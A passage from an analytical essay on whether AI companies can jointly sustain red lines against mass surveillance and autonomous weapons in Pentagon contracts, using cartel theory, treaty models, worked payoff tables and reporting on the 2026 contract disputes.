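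Firms in the pacing pattern respond only to the current state of capabilities and safety and do not punish past behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh also asked what a threat of permanent racing after any departure would add. When the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary, that threat can sustain permanent pacing only if both firms already do at least as well by pacing as by racing. The discount-factor condition meets the same obstacle when *P* is no lower than *C*, because a rival cannot deter a firm by threatening it with an outcome that is no worse for it than keeping to the limit.

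Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. In an extension of the model, a firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys a model, after a delay of *L*. A firm can race unnoticed for that long and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which it keeps even after its rival finds out and starts racing too. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Below that range no delay is short enough, and above it pacing is possible with any delay. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula gives about 0.61 units of time as the longest delay that allows pacing. With a hazard of 0.6, it falls to about 0.09. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator working inside the company.

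When the leader in this model pauses, the most advanced technology stops advancing until the rival catches up, so one firm's restraint adds some safety. In procurement, however, the disputed use can go ahead almost immediately if one supplier refuses the Pentagon's terms and a capable rival accepts them.

The part that carries over is that firms have a reason to hold back, even without a contract or an agreement, if they would all lose from the same disaster. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster affects firms only through their profits, and note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the losses to society. Conversely, profit-seeking firms have less reason to hold back when the harm falls on other people.

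Anthropic's two limits, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, differ in how far AI firms would share the harm from breaking them. If an autonomous weapon killed the wrong people, the public might turn against every company selling AI to the military, including those that had refused to take part. Firms would then share some of the harm, though much less completely than in the model. The main victims of mass surveillance would be the people under surveillance, and if the programme stayed secret, the suppliers might lose nothing. A shared limit on surveillance therefore depends more on the convictions of the firms and their staff, or on a rule that someone else enforces.

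## Whether firms can see what their rivals have agreed

Rivals can retaliate against a firm that drops a shared limit only if they find out. The conditions in the previous section assume that they find out by the next period. In classified AI work, they may find out much later or never, because each supplier has its own contract with the Pentagon, most of the contract text is secret, and the models run on networks that competitors cannot see. Hidden progress weakens restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model for the same reason.

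### Secret discounts and false alarms

George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) put detecting cheating at the centre of cartel theory. A cartel member that breaks a price agreement usually keeps the agreed price in its catalogue and gives some customers a private discount. Its rivals cannot see the discount, so they watch their own sales and grow suspicious when they lose more regular customers than chance would explain.

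Firms can infer a rival's secret discounts from their own lost orders fairly well when there are many small buyers, because chance losses average out. This works badly with one large buyer, since a lost order could also mean that the rival had a better product or that the buyer's needs changed. Stigler noted that governments often help cartels detect secret discounts by opening sealed bids in public and announcing each bidder's price. The Pentagon is a very large buyer and makes no such announcement for its classified AI deals.

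A permissive contract clause can undermine an agreement on usage limits in the same way that a secret discount undermines an agreement on prices. A firm can announce a red line and then sign wording that lets the buyer cross it. Even if the clause leaks, rivals may not be able to tell what it permits, because its meaning can depend on definitions elsewhere in the contract. They would also need to know how the Pentagon uses the model, since the Pentagon might breach a strict clause or never do what a loose one allows.

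*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), by Edward Green and Robert Porter, models firms that see the market price but not how much their rivals sell. The price falls if a rival secretly sells more, but also if demand is weak. The firms cooperate until the price drops below a trigger level, compete hard for a fixed time and then cooperate again. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this but fight anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they did not respond to low prices.

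The same reasoning extends the earlier discount-factor condition. Suppose an alarm, such as a leaked contract, goes off in each period with probability *a* if every firm is keeping the limit and *b* if one firm has secretly dropped it. The defector earns *D* every period until an alarm, after which all the firms accept the buyer's terms for good. Firms keep the limit if

*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / [(*D* − *C*) + *b*(*C* − *P*) − *a*(*D* − *P*)].

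If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, this is Friedman's condition. The table uses the same payoffs as before, *C* = 4, *D* = 10 and *P* = 2.

| Chance of an alarm if all keep the limit (*a*) | Chance if one firm secretly drops it (*b*) | Lowest discount factor at which firms keep the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.75 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.86 |
| 0 | 25% | 0.92 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.91 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.97 |
| 15% | 50% | None |

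Patient firms can sustain a commitment despite slow detection, but false alarms can make it fail however patient the firms are. A defector here earns 8 more per period than it would after a collapse, while a firm that keeps the limit earns only 2 more. The commitment therefore holds only if secretly dropping the limit makes an alarm more than four times as likely. The thresholds are higher still if the firms forgive one another after a while, as they do in Green and Porter's model.

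A dispute over one OpenAI document shows how hard it can be to interpret a warning sign about a rival's contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, released through the outlet's lawsuit, that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, told the outlet hours later to disregard the confirmation, and said days later that it was not the final text. OpenAI said it had rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon said no active contract with the company contained it. Yet on 6 February both parties had signed a document agreeing to an expanded contract with the same version number as the disputed one.

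The two denials are specific enough that a false alarm is the more likely explanation. A competitor could not check this, because the government blacked out the matching passage in the 27 February contract.

Much of what suppliers hear about one another comes from the buyer, which gains if each believes the others have given in. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that on 19 February a senior official said one lab had accepted all lawful use "at any classification level" and that the administration was confident the other two would follow. People familiar with those talks told Axios that the position was much less clear. The official was right about xAI, and OpenAI and Google did eventually sign, but at the time a rival could not tell whether the official was stating facts or applying pressure.

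### What each firm's terms prohibit

The known wording varies much more than the firms' public statements do.

| | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Basis for the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (what it sought) | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No fully autonomous weapons, even if lawful | Company statements and court records |
| OpenAI, 27 February | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | Excerpts OpenAI published |
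| OpenAI, 2 March | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data | No change announced | Excerpts OpenAI published |
| Google | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control" | The same wording, covering target selection | Press reports |
| xAI | None known | None known | Officials and unnamed sources |

Anthropic's prohibitions would have applied even to uses the law allowed, while OpenAI's contract mostly refers to existing law and policy. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argued that this choice determines who interprets the limit. If a prohibition doesn't depend on the law, the supplier can say that a use breaks the contract even if government lawyers approve it, but if the limit refers to the law, the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment".

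A clause that repeats the law forbids nothing new, but it can still be useful because it gives the company a remedy. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, made this point in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of someone else's constitutional rights, but it could treat the same conduct as a breach of its own agreement.

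Besides the two red lines it shares with Anthropic, OpenAI has a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The published contract language is narrower. It covers only decisions for which existing rules require human approval, so it would not stop the government from automating other high-stakes decisions.

OpenAI maintains that its contract fixes today's rules on weapons in place, and much depends on whether it does. The published excerpt cites a Pentagon directive by its date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence on human control refers to law, regulation and "Department policy" without any date. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues from Supreme Court precedent that "lawful purposes" refers to the law when the contract is performed, not when it is signed. The excerpt does little to support OpenAI's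 reading, though that reading could still be right if another clause incorporates the current rules.

The word "direct" leaves another gap. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team, expected OpenAI to accept the use of its models in an autonomous weapons system as long as they did not control the weapon. She pointed to a drone-swarm trial in which the models were to turn spoken commands into digital instructions. Whether this counts as helping to build a weapon depends on whether one considers the model alone or the whole system.

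Shoker also noticed that Amodei's statement of 26 February left open the possibility that Anthropic would support fully autonomous weapons once they were reliable enough. A rival relying on Anthropic's refusal would therefore have needed to know how and when Anthropic would judge their reliability.

The surveillance wording in OpenAI's Pentagon deal changed within three days. The first version covered only "private information". Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) explains that this left out location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers. EFF, a digital-rights group, also asked what "unconstrained" monitoring meant and by whose definition. The amendment on purchased data was still unsigned when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its wording.

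Lawyers disagreed about how much the amendment achieved. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects several of their reactions. Charlie Bullock called the amendment a significant improvement on surveillance but noted that it did nothing about weapons. Brad Carson thought its restriction on commercial data would go beyond current law if the Pentagon applied it in good faith, but he also described how a hostile government lawyer might escape it. The amendment cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which uses "surveillance" in a technical sense tied to intercepting communications, so searching a purchased database would not count.

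Tillipman raised a similar problem with the word "intentionally". If an analyst asks a model to map a foreign network and the answer includes detailed profiles of Americans, the Pentagon could say it never intended to monitor them. The contract would need to define domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable results, or require special handling when they occur.

OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether the contract contained this assurance. OpenAI's head of national-security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, told one critic that she had no obligation to share contract language. The company's own descriptions differ slightly. Altman wrote that work for these agencies would need a "follow-on modification" to the contract, while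 OpenAI's website refers to a new agreement, which sounds like a higher barrier.

Google's reported clause might not prohibit the two disputed uses, mass surveillance and weapons. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, drawing on reporting by The Information, quotes the parties as agreeing that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" these purposes without appropriate human oversight. "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the oversight exception appears to apply to both uses. The deal also denies Google any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. According to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, Google has never confirmed the terms of its Pentagon work, and the report that it accepted "any lawful government purpose" rests on one anonymous source.

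Even less is known about xAI. The Intercept found that OpenAI's contract of 27 February had a section headed "System Oversight", which the government had fully redacted. It found no such section in the xAI and Google documents, but this is weak evidence that the firms' terms differ, because the outlet did not yet have xAI's and Google's contracts for classified deployment.

### Control over the running model

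OpenAI's best argument is that a supplier that controls how its model runs does not have to rely on a contract's wording. The company deploys only through the cloud, involves cleared staff and runs a "safety stack", a set of safeguards that includes classifiers (programs that check how people use the model). OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the stack, which can block a prohibited request immediately, whereas a lawsuit would come months later.

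On these grounds OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It said other labs had reduced their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. The court record partly supports this argument, since Anthropic could neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor shut down a model already on the Pentagon's systems. However, thezvi wrote that Anthropic's government model came with its own refusals and classifiers, and with embedded engineers who could monitor queries. The court's account of what Anthropic could see deserves more weight because neither side contested it, but refusals trained into a model can work even if its maker cannot see the prompts.

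OpenAI was also comparing its contract with one it had apparently not read. According to thezvi, the company felt that antitrust law barred it from consulting Anthropic about terms. It qualified the comparison with "based on what we know" and said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. Altman guessed that Anthropic "may have wanted more operational control". If OpenAI's leaders had to guess at their closest rival's terms in the week they signed, a joint commitment based on those terms would have been unstable.

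OpenAI's cloud-only rule protects against autonomous weapons less completely than the company suggests. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on an "edge device", meaning hardware in or near the weapon. That is plausible for a drone that loses its connection. But cloud systems can also run automated decision-making, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) notes, though they are easier to cut off if something goes wrong. A model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to weapons elsewhere. The rule would not prevent this without classifiers that recognise such requests and a right to keep blocking them.

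That right is uncertain because the published text does not show whether OpenAI's discretion or the all-lawful-purposes clause prevails if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. In his January memo, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman reads that phrase as covering technical safeguards too. Google appears to have conceded the point, since Tom's Hardware reports that Google's agreement requires the company to help change safety settings and filters at the government's request.

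Altman told OpenAI staff he hoped the company's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also assumed that another supplier, probably xAI, would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." If he is right, OpenAI's safeguards last only as long as its models are clearly better than a more compliant rival's.

### Whether a supplier could walk away

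OpenAI could terminate its contract if the government breached it, though OpenAI says it does not expect a breach. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Kat Duffy says this freedom to leave is the only means of forcing the government to comply. Anthropic assumed it had the same freedom, and the government responded with sanctions.

Termination also comes late, because a supplier first has to discover the breach, and by then the surveillance or the strike has taken place. Tillipman explains that under ordinary procurement rules, a contractor in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards. Those rules do not automatically apply to Other Transaction Agreements, so a supplier under one has only the remedies it negotiated. When she wrote in March, OpenAI had not said which kind of contract it had. Documents released since then show that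 the classified deployment amended the July 2025 prototype deal, so OpenAI's remedies probably depend on terms it has not published, including any notice period and any chance for the government to correct a breach.

OpenAI has one practical advantage over Anthropic, because a company running a cloud service may be able to switch it off. However, Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready. A supplier whose model commanders depend on might face the same response. A threat to terminate is therefore most believable when the Pentagon can easily do without the model, but the threat then gives the Pentagon little reason to comply.

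### Whether Anthropic turned down the same deal

After OpenAI signed, Jeremy Lewin, an administration official, confirmed that it had accepted language Anthropic rejected, according to thezvi's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*. If he is right, a rival could conclude that the shared red lines never meant the same thing to both firms.

The Pentagon offered Anthropic a compromise. Bloomberg Government reported that the offer used some of Anthropic's own wording on surveillance and autonomy, but that the company thought the department could still set the restrictions aside when it considered this necessary. Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic's complaint that the "legalese" allowed the Pentagon to disregard the safeguards "at will". In one draft clause, the department promised to keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers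 thought those two words would let the Pentagon avoid keeping the promise, since it would judge what was appropriate.

Lewin's claim is plausible for the contract of 27 February, which also left important judgements to the Pentagon, but much less convincing for the amended contract. According to thezvi, in the last days of the talks with Anthropic the Pentagon agreed to drop most uses of "as appropriate" but insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. Three days after OpenAI signed, the Pentagon agreed to restrict the use of purchased personal data. Unless the Pentagon had privately made Anthropic a similar offer, OpenAI got a concession on the point that had blocked Anthropic's deal.

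In July, Warren asked the department whether it had offered any other supplier terms it had not offered Anthropic, whether all eight firms had identical language, and how xAI's language differed. The replies would settle much of this argument and show each supplier what terms its competitors had obtained.

### What the employees' letter could and could not establish

Google and OpenAI employees tried to solve this information problem with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They wanted to create "shared understanding and solidarity", according to a passage quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026). In game theory terms, they were trying to produce common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on.

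A private promise does not let both firms rely on each other to refuse the government's terms. Suppose Google will refuse only if it expects OpenAI to refuse, and OpenAI reasons the same way. If an OpenAI executive privately assures Google that OpenAI will refuse, Google knows OpenAI's position. But OpenAI does not know whether Google believed the message, so it may still expect Google to accept. A public statement works better because each firm can see that the other has seen it.

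The number of signatures grew quickly from about 200 on 26 February. Fortune reported more than 330 the next day. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* then reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. A blog post, *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), reported 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI on 28 February. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported almost a thousand. The organisers verified signatures but let people sign anonymously, and about half of the early signers gave their names.

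The letter showed that many employees at both firms wanted the limits and knew that their counterparts did too. But executives sign the contracts, and the letter contained no promise from either company's leaders to the other's. It urged them to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands, and OpenAI's leaders signed a deal the next day.

Employees can still make it harder for a firm to accept government terms. In 2018 Google gave up Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage, after a damaging internal revolt. Employee pressure had less force in 2026, when Google responded to staff protests against the classified deal with a memo saying it "proudly" worked with the military. Fortune (2026) observed that the company could now point to rivals that had accepted similar terms. Google did leave a $100 million Pentagon drone-swarm competition after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware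 reports, so accepting the general clause did not mean taking every project.

Public pressure changed the terms of OpenAI's deal but did not stop it. Tillipman attributes the amendment of 2 March to a backlash that included the letter and a user boycott. This kind of pressure works only when people can read the terms. OpenAI had published enough of its contract for critics to find the gap on purchased data, whereas xAI had published no terms for them to examine.

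The court brief supporting Anthropic was a riskier signal than an anonymous signature because senior people put their names to a legal argument against an important customer of their employers. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 30 employees of the two companies joined the brief, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. But the brief did not bind their companies, which remained free to accept the Pentagon's terms.

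### Making compliance visible

Publishing the clauses would be the easiest improvement. The published text would need to include the definitions, any right to override the supplier's safeguards, and the termination terms, because an isolated sentence can mislead. Disclosing a ban on a use reveals little about military operations, so secrecy is harder to justify for the ban than for the work itself. But as Bullock pointed out, a defence contractor may not be free to release its contract. In that case, the Pentagon would have to agree to publication or Congress would have to require it.

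Publishing the contract wording would show rivals whether a firm had signed a weaker clause, but someone would still have to examine actual use to find out whether the buyer was complying. OpenAI's staff with security clearances can do some of this work, but the company would put its own contract at risk by reporting a breach. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted by The Intercept, sees a similar conflict of interest when AI companies forecast the risks of their own products for the Pentagon.

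Independent auditors with clearances would be more credible. They could inspect a sample of requests and publish a finding for each supplier, such as "no breach found", without describing any operation. They would need access to the Pentagon's logs wherever a model runs on Pentagon systems, as Claude did. They would also need agreed definitions, because audits would add false alarms if one auditor counted an accidental profile of an American as surveillance and another did not. In the example above, even a modest rate of false alarms destroys the commitment.

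Reports to Congress could cover contracts and operations too sensitive to publish. Committees could compare all the suppliers' terms, which no supplier can do. But legislators could not pass classified details to a competing firm, so the reports would help sustain a joint commitment only if a public summary showed whether any limit had changed. The reports would also depend on lawmakers' interest. Duffy noted that by 27 February Congress had apparently contributed only a letter from four senators asking for more time to negotiate.

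Prompt notice of changes would do the most to shorten a defector's advantage. The Pentagon could tell every supplier when it altered a usage limit in one contract, or a supplier could publicly promise to announce any weakening of its own terms within a month. A public promise requires no private contact between rivals, which reduces the antitrust risk. OpenAI says the Pentagon plans a working group of AI labs and cloud providers, which might offer a channel for such notices, but the Pentagon would run it.

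Notice of a rival's agreement would have to cover what the government conceded as well as what the rival accepted, since faster news of acceptances alone would only put more pressure on the firms still refusing. If those firms also learned what protections a rival had won, as they did when OpenAI published its amendment, they could ask for the same.

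## How many firms must join, and promises that depend on others

Even if every supplier could see what its rivals had signed, a shared limit would stop the Pentagon only if enough of them kept it. Suppose *n* suppliers have models good enough for a disputed use, and the buyer needs *m* of them. If *k* firms hold the limit, the other *n* − *k* will sell without it. The limit binds the buyer only if *n* − *k* is less than *m*, which means

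*k* ≥ *n* − *m* + 1.

If the buyer needs only one of eight suppliers, all eight have to hold. If it needs three, six are enough. The difference matters a great deal even when each firm is 90% likely to hold:

| Capable suppliers (*n*) | Suppliers the buyer needs (*m*) | Firms that must hold | Chance that enough of them hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 66% |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 95% |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 43% |
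| 8 | 3 | 6 | 96% |

These percentages assume that the firms decide independently. In practice they watch one another, so one acceptance would probably make the next more likely.

The number of suppliers the Pentagon needs, *m*, may be smaller than the several it says it wants. It relied on Claude for its most sensitive work until early 2026, so *m* is probably one for many tasks. *m* could be higher if no single supplier has enough computing capacity, or if the department insists on a second model to check the first. The value of *n* is also uncertain. It is probably well below eight, the number of companies on the May list, because a firm counts only if its model can do the task.

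### How a technical lead changes the count

A large enough gap in quality lets one firm block a use alone. Suppose a task requires a score of 90 on some test, and four firms' models score 95, 85, 80 and 75. Only the leader can do the work, so its refusal is enough to block the use. If every model then improves by 10 points, three firms can do the work without any new company entering the market, and a buyer that needs only one supplier can find one unless all three refuse.

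Anthropic was close to the leader's position in February 2026, so the Pentagon had to change only one firm's mind. A buyer that can wait a few months for the other models to improve does not need to change that firm's mind.

Each new capable firm raises the number that must refuse by one, unless the buyer's needs also grow. An open-weight model counts as a supplier that is always available. If the department needs three of eight suppliers and one of the eight is an open-weight model, six of the other seven must refuse to keep the department from getting three.

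### Why members leave and outsiders stay out

Firms may leave a commitment even when enough have joined to bind the buyer. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (D'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) sets out the standard stability test for a cartel that covers only part of an industry. In the model, *k* of *n* identical firms set a price together. The firms outside the cartel take that price as given and sell as much as they profitably can. An outsider always earns more than a member because it gets the higher price without restricting its output.

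Write *I*(*k*) for a member's profit when the cartel has *k* firms, and *O*(*k*) for an outsider's. The cartel is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining:

*I*(*k*) ≥ *O*(*k* − 1) and *O*(*k*) ≥ *I*(*k* + 1).

A member deciding whether to leave must compare its current profit with what outsiders would earn once the cartel had shrunk. Its departure would lower the price, and when the number of firms is limited, the drop can be large enough to make staying more profitable. D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that such an industry always has a stable cartel. One can find it by starting with a single member and letting outsiders join one at a time until the next firm would rather stay out.

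The stable cartel may be small. In one of the paper's examples it has exactly three members in any industry of four or more firms. Here are the profits in that example for eight firms, where 100 is what each would earn without a cartel:

| Firms in the cartel | Profit of a member | Profit of an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101.6 | 103.2 |
| 3 | 103.6 | 107.4 |
| 4 | 106.7 | 113.8 |
| 8 | 133.3 | – |

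A member of the three-firm cartel earns 103.6 and would earn 103.2 if it left, while a firm outside earns 107.4 and would earn 106.7 if it joined. If all eight firms cooperated, each could earn 133.3, but the cartel that holds without enforcement gives its members less than 4% more than they would earn under full competition.

Usage limits work differently because a departure has no effect on the buyer until too few firms remain. Suppose the buyer needs three of eight suppliers, so the limit is in force only if at least six firms keep it. Each firm values having the limit in force at 5, whether or not it keeps the limit itself, and earns an extra 3 by accepting the buyer's terms. If exactly six firms keep the limit, none of them will leave, because leaving would end the limit and yield 3 instead of 5. If seven keep it, one will leave, because it can get 8 without ending the limit. Six is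 therefore stable. Zero is also stable, because a firm that refused the buyer's terms alone would give up 3 without putting the limit in force.

The buyer can easily break this coalition of six by raising its offer to one member from 3 to slightly more than 5, after which the limit collapses for everyone. A seventh member would protect the group against one such offer, but that member has a reason to leave even if the buyer doesn't raise its offer. The best seventh member is a firm that also cares about not doing what the limit forbids, because it has a reason to refuse even when its refusal isn't needed.

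### Lessons from environmental treaties

Countries that share a fishery or an atmosphere face a similar problem, and no outside authority can force them to keep a treaty. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used one model in which the number of members, the terms of the treaty and the behaviour of non-members all depend on one another, and a second, repeated game in which countries must not want to renegotiate a punishment once it is due. Both models imply that treaties without outside enforcement can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

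A simplified example shows why such agreements tend to be small or to achieve little. Suppose there are 30 countries, and cutting emissions costs a country 5 but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. If all 30 cut emissions, each gains 55. But the stable agreement has only three members. Each of them gains 6 − 5 = 1, and if one left, the other two would stop as well because their benefit of 4 would be less than the cost of 5. A fourth member would do better to leave and benefit from the other three's cuts.

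If the cost rises to 55, the stable agreement has 28 members, but each gains only 1, and even full participation would give each country only 5. In this example, many countries stay in only when there is little to gain from cooperating.

A minimum-participation clause can help: the treaty takes effect only when enough countries have joined, so a country can sign early without bearing the cost alone. If the threshold is set at all 30 countries in the first example, each would lose its whole gain of 55 by staying out. But if 29 join and one refuses, the 29 would each gain 53 by going ahead anyway, so a country that expects them to waive the clause has a good reason to stay out.

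For AI suppliers, the threat not to go ahead unless enough firms sign is more believable. If six firms must hold to a limit for it to bind the buyer and only five have signed, going ahead would not bind the buyer. Firms that care only about whether the limit is in force therefore have no reason to waive the six-firm minimum.

A clause that makes the commitment binding only once enough firms have joined would have to cover capability as well as numbers. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. A similar rule for AI firms might name the suppliers whose models could do the disputed work, because the commitment would be useless, however many firms signed, if the most capable firm stayed out and sold without the limit.

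Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. Trade restrictions could do this, but strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy, so he recommended separate but linked agreements for individual gases. AI firms could likewise make separate promises about surveillance and autonomous weapons. A firm that objects to only one use could then join only that promise, and the surveillance promise could survive if the weapons promise collapsed. However, separate promises would deter violations less, since a firm that breaks one no longer puts the other at risk.

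The comparison with treaties is seriously flawed because the Pentagon can try to break up an agreement among firms. It can pay a firm to leave, penalise those that stay, and bring in more suppliers. A country that leaves a climate agreement saves the cost of cutting its emissions, but nobody increases that saving to get it to leave. Partial success is also worth less here. Three countries that cut their emissions still reduce pollution a little, but if a limit needs six firms and only five hold to it, the buyer can go ahead. A coalition that would survive ordinary free-riding may therefore fail once the buyer starts making offers.

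### Promising to hold if the others do

Conditional commitments build a minimum participation requirement into each firm's own promise. Suppose each of four firms promises to hold the limit as long as the other three do. If all four hold, each gets a payoff of 4. If any firm accepts the buyer's terms, those still holding get −2. A firm gets 3 by accepting alone and 2 if others accept too, so the game is a stag hunt.

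Without the promises, a firm that thinks each of its three rivals is 90% likely to refuse puts the chance that all three will refuse at about 73%. Refusing is then worth 0.73 × 4 − 0.27 × 2, or about 2.4, and accepting is worth 0.73 × 3 + 0.27 × 2, or about 2.7. The firm therefore accepts, even though it would prefer that all the firms refuse and thinks each rival is very likely to do so.

With the promises in place, a firm can accept as soon as a rival does and get 2, instead of the −2 it would get if left holding alone. Holding is now worth 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × 2, or about 3.5, which is more than the firm gets by accepting. The promises work only if the firm learns of the rival's acceptance before the buyer's offer expires and before any penalty for refusing takes effect.

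In a prisoner's dilemma the promise is not enough, because a firm that accepts alone gets 6 and its rivals are released from theirs only afterwards. Requiring every firm to announce an acceptance a month before signing could solve this, because a firm's rivals could then sign on the same day. The firm would get 2 instead of 6, and all four would do better to keep the limit.

The wording also needs a starting point, because if each firm says only "I will hold if you do", the promises are kept whether every firm holds or none does. The firms could agree that each counts as holding until it gives notice, or they could give their promises to a third party that announces when it has them all. Competition law may restrict how they do either.

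The larger weakness is that any firm that breaks the pact releases the others. If each of the four firms is 90% likely to keep it, the pact has a one-in-three chance of failing, and the buyer can concentrate its pressure on the least committed member. In February 2026 that was probably xAI, which accepted several days before the other firms' leaders stated their positions. A pact that named xAI would already have released Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Leaving xAI out would have made the pact easier to form, but it would then have constrained the Pentagon only on work that Grok could not do.

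A threshold makes the promise sturdier. With eight suppliers and a buyer that needs three, each firm could promise to hold as long as at least five others do, and the pact would survive two departures. A threshold does not help if the buyer needs only one supplier.

In the four-firm example, knowing that one rival will refuse unconditionally raises the chance that all three rivals will refuse from 73% to 81%. But a firm willing to refuse unconditionally may not want to make a conditional promise, because it would find the work no more acceptable if a rival took it.

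### Sanctions for breaking a pledge

Some firms may break their promises. The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and three co-authors modelled this problem in 2022 in a race between companies to develop AI. Developers can enter a binding agreement to act safely or stay out of it, and only those that break the agreement face sanctions, either from their peers or from an institution. In the model, punishing all risk-taking could leave society worse off, because some fast development was worth the risk. Voluntary agreements backed by sanctions led to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario they considered.

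*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which Han co-wrote, describes a related race game that shows why a pledge needs a penalty. In each round, two companies choose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe adds 1 to a company's progress and Unsafe adds 1.5. Unsafe also earns the company more in that round, whatever its rival does. The company that is ahead when the race ends wins a prize of 100, and tied companies split it. However, the larger the share of rounds in which a winner chose Unsafe, the more likely it is to lose everything it has earned.

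One example is a race of nine rounds, the average length, in which a winner that always chose Unsafe would have a 60% risk of losing everything. If both companies choose Safe throughout, each gets 1 per round plus half the prize, or 59. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, it moves ahead and stands to get 110.4, with a 93% chance of keeping it. This raises its expected payoff by about 44, to about 103. A penalty above 44 would remove the temptation if the rival always detected the breach, but it would have to exceed 88 if the rival detected only half of breaches.

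Pham and colleagues use an evolutionary version of the two-company game, in which successful strategies spread, to study when companies restrain themselves without sanctions. They report that "always Unsafe" is the most common strategy when the maximum risk is 10%. At 60%, the most common strategy is to start Unsafe and then copy the rival. Only at 90% is it a conditional commitment, which starts Safe and then copies the rival.

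In these models the winner bears the risk itself. A supplier to a secret surveillance programme might not, so a pledge against such work would depend even more on sanctions. The government is the obvious institution to impose them, but here it is also the buyer asking firms to drop the limit.

### Promises that depend on rivals in company safety policies

AI companies already publish policies that depend on what their competitors do. The clauses below come from policies on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and do not address limits in government contracts. But they show how firms write conditions about competitors when they are free to choose the words.

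OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* describes the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities. When it published that version, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

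OpenAI applies these tests itself, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. The conditions are better than an unqualified right to lower safeguards whenever a rival does, and the public notice would help competitors. But the clause lets OpenAI's minimum standard fall close to that of its least careful rival, since safeguards only slightly better than that rival's could pass the last test. The clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

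Anthropic once had a similar exception, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cases in which another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic's apparent promise to pause if it could not make its models safe was therefore always conditional, although many readers took it as binding.

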